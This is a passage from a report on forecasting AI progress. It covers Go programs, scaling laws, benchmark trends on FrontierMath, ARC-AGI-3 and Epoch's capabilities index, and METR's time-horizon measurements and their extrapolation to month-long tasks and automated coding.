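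The change of method made the bigger difference. From the 1950s to 1997, chess programmers kept improving one kind of search, and each doubling of speed continued to make it stronger. Go programmers changed methods in 2006 and again around 2015, so a trend line fitted before either change described a method they would soon replace. Even Yamashita's successful prediction was partly lucky, because the progress he extrapolated had slowed before neural networks put it back on track for his date.

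Individuals, pairs and small university groups wrote most earlier Go programs, whereas 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. IBM had made a similar commitment in chess, but its spending continued a trend of improvement that was already visible. Brundage reports that experts at a meeting about a year before AlphaGo's victory generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

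In *Go-bot, Go*, published in July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto still put their hopes in randomised search. That December, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported that a neural network trained on professional games had beaten GNU Go, a traditional program, in 86 percent of games without looking ahead. GNU Go was much weaker than Zen, so the result hardly affected the record of the best programs' ranks. But in the ten months before AlphaGo played Fan, a forecaster who understood the method could have predicted an earlier date.

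## Test scores of language models

AlphaGo was years ahead of the trend because DeepMind changed both the method and the amount of computing. Developers of language models know much more about the effect of extra computing. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies train it further to make chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers can forecast how well a large model will predict text before they finish training it, but forecasting what the model will be able to do, or when, has proved much harder.

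### Scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A token assigned a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one assigned 10 percent has a loss of 2.30. A lower loss means better predictions.

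Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing, and a formula known as a scaling law describes the fall. OpenAI used this one in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

L(C) = a · C^b + c

C is the computing used in training, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI fitted the formula to smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula to forecast the final loss very accurately, without any partial results.

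That is a long extrapolation, but the horizontal axis shows computing instead of time. OpenAI knew how much computing it was about to use, but predicting a date also requires predicting when a company will pay for a training run of a given size, just as forecasting with Wright's law requires predicting production.

### From loss to a correct answer

Even when the amount of computing is known, a smooth fall in loss may not produce a smooth rise in test scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation that turns loss into scores on multiple-choice tests. It starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The tester divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, because other answers do not count. The model then gets one point if the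 correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

Each step weakens the connection with computing, because the result comes to depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. An invented question with four options shows how this can happen:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.20 | 0.45 |
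| Probability of each of the other two | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Correct option's share of the total | 43% | 42% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

A larger model can give the correct option a higher probability than a smaller model, and so have a lower loss on it, but still get the question wrong because it gives a wrong option an even higher probability. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how much probability a future model will give each wrong option.

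Problems with many steps also make scores harder to predict, because a steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden new skill. If a model has to get all 20 steps of a solution right, a 90 percent success rate per step gives a correct solution only 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time.

### How well scale predicts scores

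Some researchers had reported that test scores form a straight line against loss after a suitable mathematical transformation. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing data to see how often this held. They found a close fit in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists three kinds of exception: skills that appear abruptly, scores that get worse as models grow, and scores that fall before they rise. A better choice of measure removes some of this irregularity but not all. The review also reports that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the training data stay the same, even when developers change the size or design of the model. This is useful for planning a single project but less so for forecasting several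 years ahead, because developers are likely to change their data in the meantime.

Forecasters can predict scores more accurately without a fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of openly available models. It uses a model's scores so far and its loss on individual tokens to predict later scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But it needs a model's earlier results, so it can't forecast the scores of a model that a company will build in three years.

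Two models with the same training budget can also score very differently. For this reason, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the attainable score for a given amount of computing, after developers have refined the model, rather than the typical score. The attainable score is more useful for predicting when a capability will arrive, because the date depends on the first model to reach the threshold. This score can still rise without more computing if developers find better ways to refine their models.

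### FrontierMath and the log-odds line

Many forecasters skip computing altogether and extrapolate scores over time. A test score cannot exceed 100 percent, so it has to follow some kind of S-curve, and a straight line through the scores would eventually give nonsense. The usual remedy is to extrapolate the odds of a correct answer:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If p is the share of questions that a model gets right, the odds are p/(1 − p). On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) rises in a straight line, as in Wagenvoort's method for solar power, so the odds double at regular intervals. But on a test the ceiling seems to be known exactly.

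FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5 percent. In May 2026 Google DeepMind claimed 48 percent, though Tech Jacks Solutions noted that Epoch had not confirmed the result. By that figure, the odds of solving a problem had risen from 1:19 to nearly even in ten months, which is 4.1 doublings, or one every 2.4 months. At that rate a model would reach 97.6 percent in about June 2027, after another 5.5 doublings.

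OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026. The table compares the line with this result and three scores in between, which come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds line |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | about 5% | 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 11% |
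| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 14% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 34% |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind's claim | 48% | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6%, on a corrected set | 74% |

Until May the line fitted very well. The largest gap was five points, within the six-point margin Epoch gives for that score. A forecaster would have had good reason to trust the line, but the date it predicted was nine months too late.

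Much of the error came from the test. In a notice of 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, whereas Epoch had once estimated 7 percent. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected set of 12 June fixed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

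A model usually gets no credit for a correct solution when the answer key is wrong. The agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, scored about 35 percent on the old Tier 4 and about 72.5 percent on the new one. Its odds of success were almost five times as high on the new version, a difference equal to five and a half months of progress on the trend line. Moving the forecast earlier by that much would give about January 2027, which is still four months late.

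The highest possible score on the original test was therefore below 100 percent. If a third of the problems were impossible to get right, it was 67 percent, and the score of 48 percent in May was already well past halfway to it. Refitting the line with that maximum also gives about January 2027 for a near-perfect score. Forecasters could have made this adjustment in May, as soon as they saw Epoch's notice.

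By mid-June two scores on the corrected set pointed to an earlier date. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives 88 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 75 percent for GPT-5.5. A log-odds line through these scores, plotted at the models' release dates, reaches 97.6 percent in the first half of September 2026, almost exactly when Astra did. The close match was mostly luck, because the line would have reached 97.6 percent in late October if Claude Fable 5 had solved one fewer of the 41 problems that count towards the score (the other two of the 43 are public and don't count).

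Near the top of the scale, a single problem can shift the predicted date by months. A score of 97.6 percent is 40 out of 41 problems, and the ten-month line takes two and a half months to get there from 39. It never reaches 41 out of 41, because a perfect score means infinite odds. The date is just as sensitive to the starting score, because 5 percent of the 48 problems that counted in 2025 is only two or three problems. If the best score at launch had been the 2 percent that another model, Grok 4, got that month, the line would have reached 97.6 percent in March 2027 instead of June.

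OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems, which could give its models an unfair advantage. It had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems that counted, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. Epoch found that the difference was not statistically significant, and cheating would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had seen.

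A forecast of June 2027, give or take a year, would have been correct by the definition at the start of this report. But a year is a wide margin here, because models went from about 5 percent to nearly full marks in fourteen months. Someone who used that date to decide when to replace the test, or when to expect help with research mathematics, would have been far too late.

### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so quickly that there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar video games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the best of the leading models scored 0.50 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. Its odds were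 more than 300 times as high as those of the best model in March, which is over eight doublings in less than six months. At the rate of progress on FrontierMath, the same rise would have taken about twenty months.

The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The 62.7 percent comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models and lets a model keep notes as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9 percent on a harness that additionally preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. That run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard harness. Changing the harness multiplied the odds by about 590, a larger increase than six months of better models had produced.

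Both results are genuine. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, while the other result shows what a customer could get from this model if it came with OpenAI's software. A forecaster who predicted in March when a model would score 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3, without naming a harness, would now be right or wrong depending on which result people chose.

### Expert forecasts

Experts have also tended to underestimate progress, as the FrontierMath line did. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI specialists and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert in its surveys is substantially underestimating progress.

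A large error in a forecast score can correspond to a small error in time. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by about seven points a month near the middle of the S-curve, so a forecast that was 30 points too low at that stage would have been only about four months behind. On a test where scores rise more slowly, the same error could amount to several years. A finding that experts underestimate scores therefore shows that their dates are too late, but not by how much.

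### A steadier index

Single tests start too hard, become too easy within a year or two, and may contain mistakes. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced in October 2025. The index draws on more than three dozen tests and uses at least four scores for each model. It works rather like an Elo rating, in that a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the model's level and the test's difficulty. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

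Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. In a hindcast, a line fitted to the six record-setting models from September 2024 to August 2025 reaches 166 points in late September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. The hindcast is off by under three weeks at a lead time of thirteen months, which is better than almost any other forecast in this report.

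The hindcast uses information that a real forecaster would have lacked in August 2025, because the index didn't exist then and Epoch calculated the levels later. Individual levels are also uncertain. The 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a span equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate.

The forecast would have failed if it had started from slightly earlier data. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, although the early data are poor. Extending the older rate from the best model of April 2024 would have put 166 points in early 2029, more than two years too late. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. As in Go and DNA sequencing,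 a new method changed the rate, and nothing in the old trend showed when that would happen.

### What an index level dates

Even if the index keeps rising by 14 points a year and a forecaster correctly predicts the month it reaches 180, it is still unclear what models will be able to do then, because an average can hide large differences between skills. Lee reports that Astra scored 166 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering despite a lower overall score. If each skill improves at about the overall rate, the six-point gap between Astra's two results equals about five months of progress.

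Scores for other skills can change much more in a short time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives results for RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 27.6 percent, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 64.9 percent in November. Nobody could have predicted the date of that jump from a steady rise in an average score.

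The index doesn't include cost either. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it level with GPT-6 Astra on a different combined index, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. If a capability only matters once it is cheap enough for everyday use, its date can be months after a model first reached that level.

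Predicting performance at real work from test scores is the hardest step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The steady trend would give the right year for meeting that standard if Epoch knew the corresponding index score to within 14 points. Until a model meets the standard, that score could be 5 or 50 points above today's best models, which would take four months or three and a half years to reach at the current rate.

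## The length of tasks AI systems can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by how long the tasks they can complete take skilled humans. This avoids having to translate test scores into useful work. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI systems will complete tasks that take a month or a year.

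### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a few seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty. METR has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks.

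The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. METR repeats this for many systems, plots their time horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line.

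The curve in the third step is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a system completes 80 percent of the time was about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, which implies a β of roughly 0.86. With that value, a system with a one-hour horizon completes 80 percent of 12-minute tasks, 36 percent of two-hour tasks and 12 percent of ten-hour tasks.

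A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the system spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

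### The forecast of March 2025

In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They extrapolated this trend to estimate when AI systems would reach a horizon of 167 hours, the working time in a month. They chose a month partly because new employees often need about that long to start producing value, so a system with this horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does. Their central estimate was late 2029, with an 80 percent range from late 2028 to early 2031.

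OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. Getting from there to 167 hours takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon was half as long, reaching 167 hours would take 0.6 years longer, but if the doubling time is twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a shorter post with the same title, therefore called its dates relatively robust to measurement errors. A tenfold error in every time horizon would shift them by only about two years.

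To get the range, Kwa and colleagues repeated the extrapolation 10,000 times for each source of noise, randomly varying the tasks, the attempts, the systems included, the statistical settings and the human times. Almost none of these gave a doubling time much longer than eight months, so the range was only about two years wide. That is close to what a forecast precise to the year allows, which is one year either side. But the range left out possible changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which they said caused most of their uncertainty.

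They also fitted the trend to only the systems from 2024 and 2025, whose horizons had grown faster. This brought the date forward by about two and a half years, with a 50% chance of it falling in 2027 or early 2028. They had little confidence in this estimate because it used only six systems. A later version of the paper included newer systems, and its main range moved to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

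### Growth sped up

The faster trend turned out to be the better guide. The table shows how the estimated doubling time depends on which systems METR includes.

| Systems included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
| 2019 to 2025, later version of the paper | 207 days |
| 2019 to January 2026, larger task set | 196 days |
| Since 2023, larger task set | 131 days |
| Since 2024, larger task set | 89 days |

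The last three figures come from METR (2026). The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, because a few fast years have little effect on a trend line that starts in 2019. Someone who watched only that figure would have missed the acceleration. Later estimates of the recent rate are a little slower. The UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the 80 percent horizon, and Anthropic put it at roughly four months.

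The next table compares three later systems with the line that starts at o1's 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days.

| System | Time horizon | Released | Date on the line | Early by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | February 2026 | June 2027 | 16 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | April 2026 | September 2027 | at least 17 months |

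Less than a year after METR published the forecast, Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon sixteen months earlier than the trend line predicted. Part of the gap comes from the larger task set, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 137 minutes to 214. Reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by the same ratio would still leave it more than eleven months ahead of the forecast.

A change in training probably explains much of the acceleration. Around 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result, to make models better at long chains of actions. Kwa and colleagues had raised this possibility, but could not tell whether the method would keep producing gains or give a single boost. *METR Time Horizons* argues for something like a temporary boost. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return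 to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Developers can raise that share quickly while it is small, but it cannot exceed the whole budget. Gordon Moore used similar reasoning in his 1975 forecast for chips, which correctly predicted a slowdown but got its date wrong.

Forecasters who knew about the acceleration still underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on AI timelines, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. When she made this forecast, the longest horizon METR had measured was a little over five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her forecast implied 2.2 more doublings in thirteen months, or about one every six months.

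Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and its horizon of about 12 hours accounted for more than half of those doublings. In March Cotra wrote that her forecast had been much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Extending the 89-day trend from Opus 4.5 would have given about 120 hours. She had the figures for the faster trend in January, but she had good reason to doubt it because it covered only two years.

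### Dating month-long and year-long tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Growing from 16 hours to 167 hours, a working month, would take 3.4 doublings, and reaching 2,000 hours, a working year, would take 7.0. The table counts from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the system.

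| Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours | Date | Wait for 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | February 2027 | 1.7 years | December 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | May 2027 | 2.3 years | August 2028 |
| 196 days | 22 months | January 2028 | 3.7 years | January 2030 |

The date also depends on the starting level. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 55 hours and growth continued at the fastest of these rates, systems would have reached 167 hours by the end of August 2026. If it was 8.5 hours and growth fell back to the slowest rate, they would reach 167 hours in July 2028. These dates are 23 months apart, so a forecast of August 2027 would be within a year of both. For tasks of 2,000 hours, the same calculation gives dates from July 2027 to June 2030, so no single forecast could be within a year of both extremes.

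The trend comes close to predicting the year when AI systems will be able to complete month-long tasks, as long as the doubling time stays between 89 and 196 days. That is a big assumption, because a training method that changed the rate in 2024 could stop working, or a new method could change the rate again.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly extrapolates to time horizons of a working day, week, month and year. It resamples the systems 10,000 times to get a range of dates, and says that this range does not cover uncertainty about METR's sample of tasks. It excludes systems with time horizons above 16 hours, so Mythos Preview does not affect the fitted line.

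Leaving those systems out is reasonable because METR's set has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR kept adding new systems to the chart until May 2026, when it added the last one, Mythos. AI systems could therefore reach a time horizon of 167 hours without anyone being able to confirm it.

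Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR would have to pay several experts to spend weeks on each one. Kwa and colleagues also note that people often have to grade such work by hand. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less.

### How certain is a 12-hour horizon?

In March 2026 METR examined how much its results depended on choices in the analysis. Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had just lowered recent time horizons by up to 20 percent. METR looked most closely at Opus 4.6, then the leading system, because few tasks were long enough to test it.

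| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Lowest of METR's combined adjustments | 5 h 9 min |

In the second row, giving a system credit for more successes shortens its time horizon, which seems backwards. The logistic curve implies that a strong system almost never fails a very easy task, but real systems occasionally do. Those failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task. Counting them as successes removes this effect and shortens the time horizon.

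The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the tasks have no usable timings, so for those METR relies on an expert's estimate, which is noisier still. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. Its correction for this is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out that the right adjustment was zero.

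If every time horizon were too long by the same factor, the predicted dates would barely change. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 9 minutes removes 1.2 doublings, or less than four months of growth at the recent rate. But METR found that errors in the human completion times had little effect on 50 percent horizons for systems before Opus 4.5. An error that inflates only the latest systems' horizons makes growth look faster than it is.

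Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about an hour. Going from there to 12 hours in less than a year means a doubling every 97 days, and the same rate leads to 167 hours in February 2027. Going from one hour to 5 hours 9 minutes in that time means a doubling every 146 days. Continuing from that lower level at the slower rate leads to 167 hours in February 2028, so one uncertain measurement moves the date by a year. The lower figure combines several adjustments and may well be too low, but METR regards most of them as reasonable.

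### Exponential, S-curve or something faster

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. They present the curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

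Ge and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they measured error. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a weak system as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the length of time itself. By that measure, giving GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes instead of four produces a squared error of 16, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by only 10 percent produces one of about 188. The strongest few systems therefore determine the fit, and the earlier years of growth have little effect on it.

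By this standard the S-curve fits better, with a typical miss of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR did not fit its curve to minimise that kind of error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also tested both curves only on the data used to fit them.

Later systems provide a better test. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, and the curve passes close to its 137 minutes, so the ceiling must be below about five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published its measurement of Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours after the correction in March. Allowing for METR's larger task set raises the ceiling to at most seven and a half hours, which is still below 8.5 hours, the low end of the range for Mythos Preview. Task lengths did not level off at the ceiling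 this curve predicted, though their growth may slow one day.

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its ability to reason. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to do so in June 2026. A newer component can keep total growth going when an older one slows, much like Kurzweil's successive paradigms, but growth stops if nobody finds a third component.

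This model predicts nearly the same time horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026, and then levels off. Both predictions were too low well before July. The seven-month trend gives about four hours for that month, a third of what Opus 4.6 had already reached in February. METR's chart ends too early to show whether growth slowed after July, but the Epoch index kept rising at its usual rate until at least September, which is some evidence against a sudden stop.

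Jonas Moss concluded in a LessWrong post of February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between different trajectories. Kwa and colleagues had similarly thought that their data, which covered only about a dozen leading systems, couldn't justify a curve with more parameters than an exponential. An exponential has only two parameters and explained at least 96 percent of the variation, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues also thought it essentially impossible to predict a plateau from the data, for the same reason as with solar power.

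There is also an argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Suppose developers build an AI system that can complete every task a human expert can, however long, at least half the time. Its time horizon would then be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so time horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially as the arrival of that system approached. The hyperbola in the Sputnik story has the same shape, but an infinite time horizon, unlike infinite speed, is possible in principle. It means only that extra length no longer makes a task harder for the system.

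Kwa and colleagues accept this reasoning and add that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress before then. Neither argument is enough to predict a date, because the first rests on the assumption that such a system will exist, and the second depends on how much of the research AI can take over and whether computing power becomes the bottleneck.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

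All of these curves are based on the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 4 minutes to 8 or from 4 hours to 8. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. They let difficulty vary freely with the time a task takes humans.

Task difficulty hardly increased between lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose fairly steadily with each doubling below and above that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The researchers' two statistical models predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did, on all twelve measures they used.

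They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But as horizons rose from about 4 minutes (GPT-4, early 2023) to 39 minutes (o1, end of 2024), the leading systems passed through the range where longer tasks were barely harder. Some of the growth since 2023 probably reflects this, so a forecaster should not assume that the next tenfold increase will come as easily.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's underlying ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's points almost exactly. The steady trend may therefore be a trend in ability, which happened to look like a trend in task length because the two were roughly proportional over most of the range.

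A forecaster who uses a trend in ability to predict when AI systems will complete month-long tasks has to know how difficult those tasks are, and nobody has measured that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty for tasks of up to 30 hours should continue for longer ones. If difficulty rises more steeply for longer tasks, time horizons will grow more slowly even if ability improves at the same rate. If difficulty levels off again, time horizons could rise sharply.

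### What a month-long task would mean

A time horizon reflects capability more directly than an index score does, but still imperfectly. METR's human times come from people who are new to the problem. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve a few issues from METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the staff's times would predict.

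At those ratios, a 167-hour task in METR's sense might take an experienced employee 9 to 33 hours. To do what such an employee does in a month, an AI system would need a horizon 5 to 18 times as long, or 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings. That adds seven months to a year at the 89-day rate, and 15 to 27 months at the 196-day rate. The ratios are rough because they come from only a handful of issues.

Real work also tends to be messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether a mistake is costly or the situation keeps changing. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and the average task had 3.2 of them. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, which suggests that messiness delays a capability without changing the rate of progress. But no task had more than 8 of the features, and writing a good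 research paper would have between 9 and 15, so they could not test whether this holds for work that messy.

Requiring higher reliability adds a further delay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord used the seven-month trend to calculate that tasks AI systems complete half the time would reach 80 percent success about 14 months, or two doublings, later. The gap has since widened. Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about 70 minutes, a tenfold difference, or 3.4 doublings. METR thinks its method exaggerates this gap. It does not report a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more short tasks with almost no errors in them.

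The trend also covers only certain kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundredth as long as software's, systems would reach any given task length 6.6 doublings later, or 1.6 to 3.6 years at the rates above.

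### Dating an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the trend to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. It defines this as an AI system so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group extends the growth in time horizons to the level it thinks such a system would need. In early 2026 a METR researcher published a simplified version of this model, which forecasts near-full automation of AI research.

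At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. By April 2026, when the group estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, he had moved it to mid-2028. Revising a date by more than a year within a few months is reasonable when the trend speeds up, but it shows that the earlier date could not be relied on to the year.

The forecaster has to choose the required horizon and the shape of the curve. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 and assumes the first doubling takes four months. In the second column, each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and in the last column, 10 percent more.

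| Required horizon | Doublings get faster | Constant doubling time | Doublings get slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month) | April 2027 | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | December 2027 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | June 2028 | September 2029 | October 2031 |

These figures are illustrations, not the group's own. With a constant doubling time, the predicted date for ten-year tasks is more than two years later than the date for month-long tasks. For ten-year tasks, the predicted date varies by more than three years depending on the curve. For month-long tasks, the three curves give dates within about three months of each other, so even a good measurement at 167 hours would provide little evidence about which curve was right.
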